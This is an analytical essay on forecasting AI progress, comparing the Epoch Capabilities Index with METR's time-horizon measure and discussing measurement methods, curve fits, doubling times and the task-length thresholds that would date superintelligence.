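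Ho and colleagues set the scale's zero and unit by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language understanding, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. The public index, described in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, instead sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and a medium-effort version of GPT-5 at 150.

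Because of these choices, the ECI can't be used to say that one model is "twice as capable" as another. GPT-5's score is 1.66 times GPT-4's on the paper's scale and 1.19 times GPT-4's on the public one, and neither ratio is meaningful. Epoch AI describes single values as meaningless by themselves, but says the scale is linear, so in theory a gain of ten points should be equally impressive anywhere on it. The ECI is at best an interval scale, so scores can rise at a steady or increasing rate but can't have a doubling time.

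So far, measured capability has risen in nearly straight lines. In the paper's units, the best models improved by 0.55 a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. A line with one bend in April 2024 fits better, and its slope nearly doubles there, from 0.35 to 0.69 a year. On the public scale, Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports gains of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterward. The later rate is consistent with Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year since September 2024.

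The evidence for the bend is good but not conclusive. When Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on artificial data with no acceleration, it detected an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average. The bend in the real data, a factor of 1.95, also fell just short of their threshold of 2. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of faster progress in three of the four measures it examined. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described the data best.

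### One record on two scales

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50 or 80 percent, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, the research organisation that developed the measure, publishes its estimates in minutes and hours. The table compares GPT-4 and GPT-5 on this scale and three others. The horizons are METR's January 2026 estimates, and the scores in the last row come from *A Definition of AGI* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues.

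| Scale | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECI, public scale | 126 | 150 | 24 points |
| ECI, scale of the 2025 paper | 1.60 | 2.65 | 1.05 units |
| 50% time horizon | 3.5 minutes | 214 minutes | 61-fold, or 5.9 doublings |
| A test of general ability, out of 100 | 27 | 57 | 2.1-fold, with no room to double again |

The first three rows fit together closely. Ho and colleagues compared their ability scores with METR's horizons and found that the following formula accounted for about 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon:

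time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The 50 percent time horizon doubles each time the ECI rises by about four points on the public scale. This relationship gives horizons of 3.8 minutes for GPT-4 and 181 minutes for GPT-5, close to METR's figures. When the ECI rises linearly over time, the horizon in minutes therefore grows exponentially.

The two charts are consistent, although the ECI chart alone can give the impression of steady progress and the horizon chart alone can give the impression of runaway growth. A forecaster who extends the ECI line by another 24 points expects the same models at the same time as one who extends the horizon by another 5.9 doublings. Changing the scale does not change the forecast date, as long as the forecaster converts both the curve and the threshold.

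The date does change if someone draws a straight line on a scale where the record is curved. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon grew by about 210 minutes, or 61-fold, in 29 months. Another 210 minutes over the next 29 months would bring it to about seven hours in January 2028, while another 61-fold increase would bring it to about 218 hours, more than five working weeks. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was already 12 hours, so the straight line in minutes was too low within six months. Once forecasters agree on a unit with a true zero, they can use data to determine the shape of the growth.

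By the same formula, the slope of 0.35 before the April 2024 bend means that the horizon, in minutes, doubles every 6.4 months, and the slope of 0.69 after it means a doubling every 3.3 months. The growth could be exponential in each period, but no single doubling time covers both. The conversion from ECI scores to minutes is also rough here, since Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90 percent acceleration on the ECI but only a 40 percent acceleration in METR's horizon, starting six months later.

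### Was the index designed to show exponential growth?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam says the ECI is designed to reflect exponential growth in capabilities. His rule of thumb is that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent horizon. If he is right about the design, a rising ECI would be poor evidence of exponential growth, because the designers would have built that growth into the scale.

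The method doesn't support this reading. The fit uses only benchmark scores, not release dates, computing power or task lengths, so it doesn't force ability to rise at any particular rate. If companies had stopped improving their models in 2024, the line would have gone flat. The match with the logarithm of the time horizon is also an empirical finding, which Ho and colleagues made by comparing two sets of measurements.

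Naam's remark is closer to the truth if it refers to odds. Rearranging the logistic formula gives

log(score / (1 − score)) = α × (C − D)

so each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success on a benchmark by the same factor. Linear growth in the ECI implies exponential growth in those odds, exactly as with Elo. But the factor varies from one benchmark to another. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 multiplies the odds on WinoGrande by 2.9, which is one and a half doublings. On a benchmark with a slope three times as steep, it multiplies them by 23, or four and a half doublings. In METR's minutes it is almost six. A forecaster who wants a value of T from the ECI has to go outside the index to get one.

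Even the link between ability and odds comes from the choice of formula. Ho and colleagues also tried a formula in which the score rises in a straight line with ability and stops at 0 and 100 percent. Between those limits, an extra unit of ability adds a fixed number of percentage points instead of multiplying the odds. This formula fit about as well as the logistic curve (each explained roughly 87 percent of the variation in scores), so the benchmark data don't clearly favour either one.

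### The case that capability has no scale

This ambiguity leads to the more general objection that nobody has an interval scale for AI capability, let alone a ratio scale. A chart of AI progress therefore has no good quantity to put on its vertical axis.

The objection starts from the difference between a score and the ability it stands for. If we used a spelling test to measure how well people write, someone with a much higher score would probably be the better writer, so the scores would rank people at least roughly. But the difference between 60 and 70 correct words need not reflect the same difference in writing ability as that between 80 and 90, and doubling the score certainly doesn't mean writing twice as well. To infer the size of differences in writing ability from the scores, we would need an exact, known relation between spelling and writing. The relation between benchmark scores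 and capability is neither exact nor known.

Combining many benchmarks doesn't remove the problem. The spacing of ECI scores depends on the assumption that all benchmarks have response curves of the same shape, differing only in position and steepness. If the shapes differ in unknown ways, the data determine little more than the order of the models, and the stretching argument applies again.

The choice of tests can also affect the measured trend. Benchmark designers write new tests to separate the best current models from one another. Since 2024, many new tests have covered mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills reasoning models are best at. Part of the acceleration of April 2024 might therefore come from the index giving more weight to those skills. Ho and colleagues dropped random groups of benchmarks a hundred times and still found a median pace of 0.54 units a year,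 so the overall trend doesn't depend on a few tests. But random removal wouldn't correct a bias that most of the newer tests share. METR's horizon isn't a fully independent check either, because its tasks come largely from software work.

The time horizon has a true zero and is measured in minutes, so the objection about arbitrary scales doesn't apply to it. But treating it as a direct measure of capability gives implausible results. METR estimated the 50 percent horizon at 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to minutes, that one upgrade would be a bigger advance than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5, and few people who have used both models would describe it that way.

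Measuring ability in minutes may also exaggerate differences, because the time people need tends to rise steeply with the difficulty of a task. Most adults can multiply 6 by 7 in a second but might need months of study to solve one problem from a graduate course. If working time grows exponentially with difficulty, an AI system that improved by equal steps of difficulty would show exponential growth in its time horizon. The logarithm of the horizon would then be a better measure of ability, because the exponential would come from how long people take on hard tasks.

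### Anchoring the scale to time or money

A defender of the time horizon can answer that we don't need to measure capability itself. Employers buy labour by the hour, so if last year's AI system could reliably do only jobs that take a person four hours, and this year's can do eight-hour jobs, the length of job has doubled in a unit that matters outside AI research. Similarly, the price customers will pay for a better model shows how much the improvement is worth to them, even though it doesn't show how much cleverer the model is.

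I find this reply convincing as far as it goes.

How long a job AI systems can finish is an empirical question, and "twice as long" has a plain meaning. A company that wants to know when AI could take over its four-hour tasks can use the doubling time for job length without any theory of intelligence.

But a task's length in human time depends on who is timed. Naam notes that METR times people with general programming skill, and that a specialist in the task's field might finish up to ten times faster. A constant tenfold gap, which is 3.3 doublings, would only shift the dates, by a little over a year at four months per doubling.

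The choice of tasks matters more. Naam compared the 80 percent horizons implied by benchmarks with records of real research work inside OpenAI and Google. The benchmark figure was 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's, although all three were in minutes of human work. He adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks, so the exact OpenAI ratio depends on that correction. He reports that the gap is widening. If so, horizons on benchmark tasks and on real work have different doubling times, and a forecaster can't convert one into the other with a fixed factor.

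Measuring capability in money avoids having to decide whose time to count, but prices depend on more than ability. Competition can lower the price of a task that AI does well, so a system might become far more useful while its maker earns less from each job.

Human working time is also limited as a scale for superintelligence because researchers can place a task on it only if people can finish the task, or if there is at least a credible estimate of how long they would take. Researchers have no such time to record for a proof that no mathematician has found. The scale becomes hardest to use just above the best human performance, where superintelligence would begin.

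## Extrapolating the time horizon: how it is measured and which curve fits

For work that people can finish, the time horizon comes closest to the kind of measure required for the date formula. It has a true zero, and METR's estimates go back to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. On a logarithmic axis the points lie close to a straight line, and forecasters often take their doubling time from that line. Whether they should depends on how METR converts test results into minutes, and on whether an exponential fits those minutes better than other curves.

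### From test runs to a doubling time

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that the time human experts need for a task strongly predicts whether an AI system will complete it. Models from early 2025 almost always succeeded on tasks that take people less than four minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks that take more than about four hours. METR attributed this to AI agents having more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out single steps.

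*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the current version of the method, which turns this finding into a measurement in five steps.

1. Assemble the tasks. METR uses 228 of them, mostly in software engineering, grouped into 79 families. A short one might be to look up a fact, a longer one to train a classifier. A program scores each answer automatically.
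2. Time people. Software engineers typically make about four attempts at each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times (for one hour and four hours, that is two hours). For 29 percent of the tasks it had no valid timing, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's value instead.
3. Run each AI model on the tasks several times and record every success and failure. How long the AI takes doesn't matter.
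4. Fit a logistic curve to each model's results: ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t). Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes people t minutes, a rises with the model's ability, and b is how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. The 50 percent horizon h is the length at which p is one half, which works out as h = 2^(a/b).
5. Fit a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons: log₂(h) = c + d × release date. The doubling time is 1/d.

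Suppose a model completes 80 percent of the tasks that take people 15 minutes and 20 percent of those that take four hours. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. The long tasks are four doublings longer and the odds are 16 times worse, so each doubling of length halves the odds. The odds are even after two doublings, at one hour. The model therefore has a 50 percent horizon of one hour and an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes. In the equation, b is 0.69 and a is 4.09.

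Now suppose three models come out 200 days apart, with horizons of 4, 16 and 32 minutes. The base-2 logarithms are 2, 4 and 5, and the best straight line through them rises by 3 in 400 days, so the doubling time is 133 days. At the middle model's date, the line is at 12.7 minutes rather than the measured 16, and the difference counts as scatter in the regression.

Release dates are used only in step 5. The first four steps don't force later models to have longer horizons, so the growth is an empirical finding. Nguyen and Fithian stress this point and don't dispute the growth.

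### How the record has changed

METR's estimate of the doubling time depends heavily on the starting year.

| METR's estimate | Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper, 2025 | 2019–2025 | 207 days | 3.4-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 | Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 | Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Time Horizon 1.1, January 2026 | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

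Ten doublings take 5.7 years at the rate in the first row and 2.4 years at the rate in the last. A forecaster who uses the longest record assumes that the recent speed-up is temporary, while one who uses the shortest assumes that it will last. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* put the current pace at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, but expected it to slow again in 2026 or 2027. The reason it gave was that AI companies had been shifting compute, from a small base, into reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. A company that spends 1 percent of its compute on reinforcement learning can increase that amount a hundredfold within the same compute budget, but only once. After that, the compute it spends on reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the whole budget.

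Part of the speed-up in the table came from remeasuring old models. Time Horizon 1.1 used a larger set of tasks, which lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent (METR, 2026). Together, the 35 percent fall and the 55 percent rise multiply the ratio between the two models' horizons by 2.4, which adds one and a quarter doublings over the same period. METR noted that the new doubling time lay within the old confidence interval. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the interval describes what an entirely new set of tasks might give, and these two sets share many tasks, so they should give closer results.

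Estimates for individual models also change. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the METR researchers behind the method, opens with a figure of 4 hours and 50 minutes (290 minutes) for Claude Opus 4.5. The January suite raised it to 320 minutes, and METR's later figure is 293. In March 2026 METR corrected its modelling, which cut the estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. Such a correction has little effect on forecast dates, because a 20 percent cut is a third of a doubling, or about a month at the fastest rate in the table.

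The human times are another source of error. METR treats each time as exact, although it is often based on a few attempts or an expert's estimate, and excludes failed attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, because the times of successful attempts understate the difficulty of a task that half the engineers abandon. If METR's testers as a group were slower or faster than typical engineers by as much as individual testers differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3.

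The doubling time, however, moved by less than 10 percent in every variation. This makes sense, because multiplying all horizons by the same number shifts the line on the logarithmic chart without tilting it. An error that grows with task length would tilt it. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have introduced such an error by giving the harder tasks to stronger engineers, and the public data can't rule this out. If those engineers worked twice as fast as the people who timed the easy tasks, correcting for it would double the long horizons relative to the short ones. The record from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would then contain 6.9 doublings instead of 5.9, and the average doubling time over those 29 months would be 4.2 months instead of 4.9. The analysis is an unreviewed forum post, and AI wrote nearly all of its code, but the author published the code, so anyone can check it.

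### Why the tasks ran out

To find a model's 50 percent horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and by early 2026 it was running short of them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left METR with little evidence of where the model's ability ended. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy", and the 95 percent confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

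That interval spans 3.6 doublings, which is more than ten months of progress even at one doubling every 89 days. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration over those months might be a statistical artefact.

When a model's 50% time horizon is longer than any task in the suite, one extra success or a slightly different slope can shift the estimate by months of apparent progress. Suppose the longest tasks take people 16 hours, and a model solves six of the ten tasks of that length. If each doubling of task length halves the odds of success, the horizon is 24 hours. Had the model solved seven, it would be 37 hours. If the odds instead fell by a factor of 1.4 per doubling, seven successes would give a horizon of about 92 hours.

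Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that the test has the fewest tasks at the longest lengths, and that the human times for these tasks are the most likely to be guesses. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best time horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of it being under 15 hours. She noted that the trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 hours. When Opus 4.6 was estimated at 12 hours, she did not take the figure literally but still thought her forecast had been much too conservative.

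In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart with a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" and warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In June, it got three incompatible values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and didn't consider them robust.

Forecasters have since filled the gap by converting index scores into hours. Naam reproduces a chart in which Todd used the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, to estimate that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Such estimates may be reasonable for current ability, but they can't show whether horizons are still growing exponentially. The conversion assumes that a fixed number of index points always doubles the horizon, so a steadily rising index will produce an exponential horizon.

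### The update of November 2026

METR responded by building harder tests. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published on 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated publicly available models on abilities that matter for AI research and warned that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

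Models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Epoch AI had already argued that mathematics and coding are natural targets for reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers, and that the acceleration since 2024 may not extend to work that is harder to check. An exponential fitted to easily checked tasks does not give a doubling time for tasks that are harder to check.

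METR can't add longer, harder tasks to its test suite without making the measurements less exact. Timing four engineers takes two hours of paid work for a half-hour task and about 670 hours for a month-long one. Testers are also more likely to give up on long tasks, so METR has to estimate more of the human times, and people have to score the open-ended tasks.

METR now models a capability index, the MCI, as well as the time horizon. An index that isn't tied to an outside unit, such as time, can combine many kinds of tests, but its scores are harder to interpret, a trade-off that Nguyen and Fithian describe for the ECI. If the MCI works the same way, it can rank models on tasks that nobody has timed, but its scores, like the ECI's, have no doubling time.

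### Are all doublings equally hard?

METR's logistic curve assumes that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced log₂(t) in step 4 with a flexible function of it, f, and let the data determine its shape:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b × f(log₂ t)

Each AI model has its own a, while b and f are the same for all models. If METR's assumption is right, f should be a straight line. Their fullest version also lets two tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and lets tasks from the same family share part of that difficulty. They compared the versions by how well each predicted results it had not been fitted to.

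The function f was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their version also predicted success better overall than the baseline, a variant of METR's method in which b is the same for every model.

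Given this finding, the acceleration after 2024 would look sharper if we measured progress in difficulty instead of minutes. GPT-4, at about 4 minutes, was near the bottom of the flat stretch, and OpenAI's o1, which Lee puts at 40 minutes, was past it by December 2024. The 3.5 doublings between them took 21 months, or six months each, even though most of them were easy. The next 2.9 doublings, from o1 to Opus 4.5, were all on the steeper part, yet they took less than a year, or about four months each.

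### The logistic challenge

In its original paper, METR compared exponential, linear and hyperbolic curves and found that the exponential fit substantially better. On a logarithmic scale, the exponential accounted for 98 percent of the variation (R² = 0.98). METR also tried a logistic curve, discussed only in an appendix, and reported that its inflection point lay far in the future.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) reports the opposite result from METR's data. Its logistic curve, fitted to 15 leading models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, has its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper was posted. Ge, Bastani and Bastani aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own, and they accept that continued exponential growth is plausible.

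The two fits disagree largely because they penalise errors differently. METR's regression uses the logarithm of the horizon, so missing by a factor of two counts the same for a model with a one-minute horizon as for one with a three-hour horizon. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself. Their curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, which correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. They acknowledge that the two figures are not directly comparable. An error of 5 minutes is small for GPT-5 but ten times GPT-3.5's horizon of about 30 seconds. Ge and colleagues' fit therefore mostly describes the last few models, and a logistic curve is almost straight over a short stretch near its inflection point.

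The logistic curve wasn't meant as a forecast, but its ceiling can be checked against later models. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, and GPT-5 came out two months after that. GPT-5's horizon on METR's older tasks was about 138 minutes, so the ceiling can't be much above 276 minutes, or 4.6 hours. METR revised GPT-5's horizon upward, which raises the limit to about seven hours. METR's central estimate for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in the same month as the paper, was 12 hours. Mythos Preview followed with at least 16 hours.

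The single logistic curve and the seven-month exponential therefore both failed almost immediately. Starting from Opus 4.5's time horizon of 293 minutes in late November 2025, a doubling time of 207 days gives 7.4 hours for the end of March 2026, and a doubling time of 89 days gives about 13 hours. The new measurements are noisy, but they lie closest to the fastest of METR's estimates.

A single logistic curve also cannot match the shape of METR's record, wherever the curve's ceiling lies. On a logarithmic chart, a logistic curve is steepest at the beginning and flattens from there, with its slope halved by the inflection point, but METR's record got steeper after 2023.

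The second model that Ge and colleagues propose can do so, because it combines two technologies. One is the base language model and the other is the training that teaches it to reason step by step:

horizon = constant × base × (1 + weight × reasoning)

In this fit, base ability and reasoning ability each follow a logistic curve, and reasoning ability is set to zero for models without it. The inflection point is 21 November 2024 for base ability, ten weeks after OpenAI released its first reasoning model, and 6 June 2026 for reasoning ability. On this account, reasoning models arrived just as growth in base ability was starting to slow, and the two curves together looked like one exponential.

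This version is harder to refute. Reasoning ability can at most double after its inflection point in June 2026, and so can base ability, so the final horizon is less than four times the curve's value for that month. Growth should then have been slowing in the second half of the year. METR's tasks changed between June and November, and a slowdown that began in June would still be slight, so the exponential improvement reported in November counts against the model without ruling it out. The statistical support for the model is modest. Its mean squared error of 204 is lower than METR's 340, but it has more parameters, and Ge and colleagues measured both errors on the data they had used for fitting. It also fit worse than their own single logistic curve, which newer AI models exceeded within weeks.

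### Why early data can't settle the question

Suppose the horizon is one hour today and at first doubles every four months. The table compares exponential growth with two logistic curves, with ceilings of 64 and 6,400 hours.

| Months from now | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 6,400 hours | Logistic, ceiling 64 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 8 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 12 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.2 |
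| 16 | 16 | 16 | 13 |
| 24 | 64 | 63 | 32 |
| 32 | 256 | 246 | 51 |
| 40 | 1,024 | 883 | 60 |

The curves are almost the same for the first year, even though the two ceilings differ by a factor of 100. After that year, the lowest curve is only 10 percent below the exponential. After two years, it has reached its inflection point and is still at half the exponential. Half of METR's central estimate for Opus 4.6 would be six hours, which is within the confidence interval, so a single measurement that noisy isn't enough to tell whether growth has already passed its inflection point.

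A high R² doesn't show that growth is exponential rather than logistic. If the 64-hour logistic is sampled every four months from the start to its inflection point, a straight line fitted to the logarithms has an R² of 0.99, which is higher than METR reported for its exponential. A more useful check is whether the latest points fall consistently below the exponential trend line, and up to May 2026 they fell above it.

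### Every exponential ends

A more general objection, which doesn't depend on any curve fit, is that growth uses up money, energy, data or easy improvements, so no physical quantity has ever grown exponentially without limit and AI progress must level off too.

Growth in the time horizon must eventually level off, but that alone doesn't tell us when the horizon will reach a given threshold. The date depends on where growth levels off relative to that threshold. If a horizon starts at 16 hours and at first doubles every four months, an unlimited exponential reaches an arbitrary target of 1,000 hours in 24 months. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 10,000 hours takes about two weeks longer, one with a ceiling of 2,000 hours takes 28 months, and one with a ceiling of 1,100 hours takes 38 months. With a ceiling of 900 hours, the horizon never reaches the target. A critic who can't say where the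 ceiling is has given a reason to doubt the forecast, but not a reason to prefer a later date over the original one or over "never".

People who expect long exponential growth often reply that a series of S-curves can add up to an exponential. Each technology levels off, but another takes over, as Kurzweil expected for computer hardware. Suppose each new method multiplies the time horizon by eight before it levels off, and a new one arrives every year. The horizon then doubles every four months on average for as long as new methods keep coming, and three methods produce nine doublings in three years. If the third method arrives a year late, those nine doublings take four years, and the average doubling time rises to 5.3 months. The trend on the chart therefore partly reflects how often researchers have had major new ideas.

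Ge and colleagues put this reply into mathematical form. They multiply k logistic curves together, with inflection points at regular intervals of length α, and prove what the product does over time x. Before the first inflection point, capability grows exponentially, in proportion to e^(kx). After the last one, it levels off. In between it is roughly

exp(−(α/2) × (k − x/α)²)

They describe the middle period as continued exponential growth with a shrinking base. The growth rate in this formula is k − x/α, so it starts at k and falls steadily to zero as one technology after another matures. A fixed set of technologies therefore produces one long slowdown. Growth stays steadily exponential only if new technologies keep joining the set, and it accelerates, as it did after 2023, only if they arrive faster or matter more than earlier ones.

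Ge and colleagues conclude that exponential progress will end if breakthroughs stop. A defender of the trend can answer that breakthroughs have been common for a decade, and that AI companies are now spending far more to find them. Both points are reasonable. The two sides disagree about how often future breakthroughs will come, and a curve fitted to past time horizons provides little evidence about that.

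### The case for faster than exponential growth

Some forecasters think time horizons will grow faster than exponentially. One of their arguments is based on how AI systems fail at long tasks. Suppose a system makes serious errors at random, averaging one for each hour the task would take a human. Its chance of completing a t-hour task without an error is e^(−t), which gives a 50 percent horizon of 0.69 hours. If the system notices and repairs half of its errors, it can carry on after those, and the horizon doubles to 1.4 hours. Further equal increases in the share repaired produce hyperbolic growth. The horizon is 1.7 hours at 60 percent, 2.3 at 70, 3.5 at 80 and 6.9 at 90, and it is infinite at 100 percent.

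The result depends on whether those steps stay equal. The remaining errors are likely to be the hardest to notice, so raising the share of errors repaired from 90 to 100 percent may take much longer than raising it from 50 to 60. If the share of unrepaired errors only halves in each period, the horizon grows exponentially.

A second argument for faster-than-exponential growth comes from the definition of the time horizon. An AI system that matched human experts on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. If such a system will ever exist, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. This assumes that the experts themselves succeed at least half the time on tasks of any length. METR's timings don't support that assumption, since no tester succeeded on some tasks. Even if the argument is correct, the faster growth might begin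 only at horizons far longer than any METR has measured.

If longer tasks required few skills that shorter ones didn't, each doubling of task length would add less difficulty than the last, and the function f that Nguyen and Fithian estimated would flatten for long tasks. Above 30 minutes, f stays close to a straight line, so there is no sign yet that the added difficulty is shrinking. The fall in METR's doubling time fits superexponential growth, but it fits just as well a single switch from one exponential to a faster one when companies introduced reasoning models.

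Whether doubling times stay constant or shrink affects forecast dates far more than it affects the next year's data. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the last. Three doublings then take 10.8 months instead of 12, a gap of about five weeks, which METR could hardly detect. After 40 months, the horizon would have doubled ten times under steady growth, but it would be infinite if doubling times kept shrinking at this rate.

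## Setting the threshold: what value would count as superintelligence

A growth curve gives a date for superintelligence only after someone decides which value on it counts as superintelligence. No capability measure has an agreed threshold. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that the test of general ability on which GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57 takes a well-educated adult as its standard. A score of 100 would therefore mean AGI, and the test couldn't measure anything beyond it. The ECI has no upper limit, but its unit is a convention, so a forecaster would still have to argue that a particular score is far above the best humans. Forecasters have been more willing to name a task length, and have considered lengths from a month to more than a century.

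### Dates from a 16-hour horizon

In March 2026 METR measured the 50 percent time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. The table treats 16 hours as the exact value at the end of that month and counts a work-month as 167 hours and a work-year as 2,000. It applies the date formula with three doubling times: METR's fastest, the four months that some forecasters prefer, and METR's original 207 days.

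| Threshold | Doublings needed | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 207 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month (167 hours) | 3.4 | January 2027 | May 2027 | February 2028 |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | December 2027 | July 2028 | March 2030 |
| Three work-years (6,000 hours) | 8.6 | April 2028 | February 2029 | February 2031 |

METR (2026) describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI system can replace with a 50 percent success rate, and adds that AI usually finishes much faster than a person would. A horizon of one work-year therefore doesn't mean that a system works unattended for a year.

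Tripling the threshold from one work-year to three delays the forecast date by five to eleven months. Switching from the fastest doubling time to the slowest, a factor of 2.3, delays the date for one work-year by 27 months. At 89 days per doubling, a forecaster would have to raise the threshold from one work-year to about 600 to get the same delay. Someone who wants a better date should therefore spend more effort on the doubling time than on the threshold.

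An error in the starting value also moves the date less than one might expect. If the 16 hours is off by a factor of 100, the date moves by 6.6 doublings (log₂ 100), which is about 19 months at the fastest rate and just under four years at the slowest. Errors this large are possible. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimated that the 50 percent horizon on software tasks with easily checked results was about 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks, and called a factor well above 100 plausible. The author had expected a factor of about four. Even on METR's own tasks, the 95 percent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, a span of three and a half doublings.

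But a work-year is only seven doublings away. At four months per doubling, the wait would be less than six weeks if the true starting value were 1,600 hours, and four and a half years if it were ten minutes. Because the wait depends on the logarithm of the starting value, such errors are small compared with a wait of several decades, but not compared with one of two years.

A threshold also applies only to the set of tasks it was chosen for. When METR revised its task suite in January 2026, it acknowledged that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which changed the quantity it was estimating. A forecaster who had set the threshold at one work-year on the old tasks would have to reconsider it for the new ones.

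### How often the AI has to succeed

A threshold has to state a success rate as well as a task length, because few employers would give a year's work to a system that fails half the time. METR reports task lengths at a 50 percent success rate because that is the easiest rate to estimate. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to convert these lengths to other success rates. He assumed that an AI system has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. The conversion follows from this assumption in three steps.

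1. A task twice as long has the square of the success rate. A system with a 50 percent chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25 percent chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's.
2. The chance of success on a task of length t is therefore 2^(−t/T₅₀), where T₅₀ is the 50 percent horizon. Like a radioactive atom, the system has a half-life.
3. The horizon at success rate p is T₅₀ × ln(p) / ln(0.5).

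The 80 percent horizon is 0.32 times the 50 percent horizon, since three stretches of work at 80 percent each give a success rate of 51 percent. The factor is about 1/7 for 90 percent, 1/69 for 99 percent and 1/693 for 99.9 percent. Each further "nine" of reliability divides the horizon by ten, and it takes 3.3 doublings to make up the difference. Ord put that at two years when the doubling time was seven months. With a doubling time of four months, it is 13 months.

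Under this model, a 99 percent success rate on year-long tasks requires a 50 percent horizon of 69 work-years. Reaching that from 16 hours takes 13 doublings, which at four months each moves the date from July 2028 to August 2030. Requiring 99 percent success instead of 50 percent therefore delays the date more than raising the threshold from a work-month to three work-years does.

The constant-hazard model fit Claude 3.7 Sonnet fairly well. METR estimated that system's horizons at 59 minutes for 50 percent reliability and 15 minutes for 80 percent, and Ord considered the difference between their ratio of 0.25 and the predicted 0.32 to be within the margin of error. The model doesn't fit Claude Opus 4.5, whose 50 percent horizon on METR's original suite was 4 hours 49 minutes. A constant hazard predicts an 80 percent horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27. Between the two systems,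 the 50 percent horizon doubled 2.3 times and the 80 percent horizon less than once. Estimates for single systems are noisy, but if this pattern held, a forecaster who required 80 percent reliability would need a much longer doubling time as well as a lower starting value.

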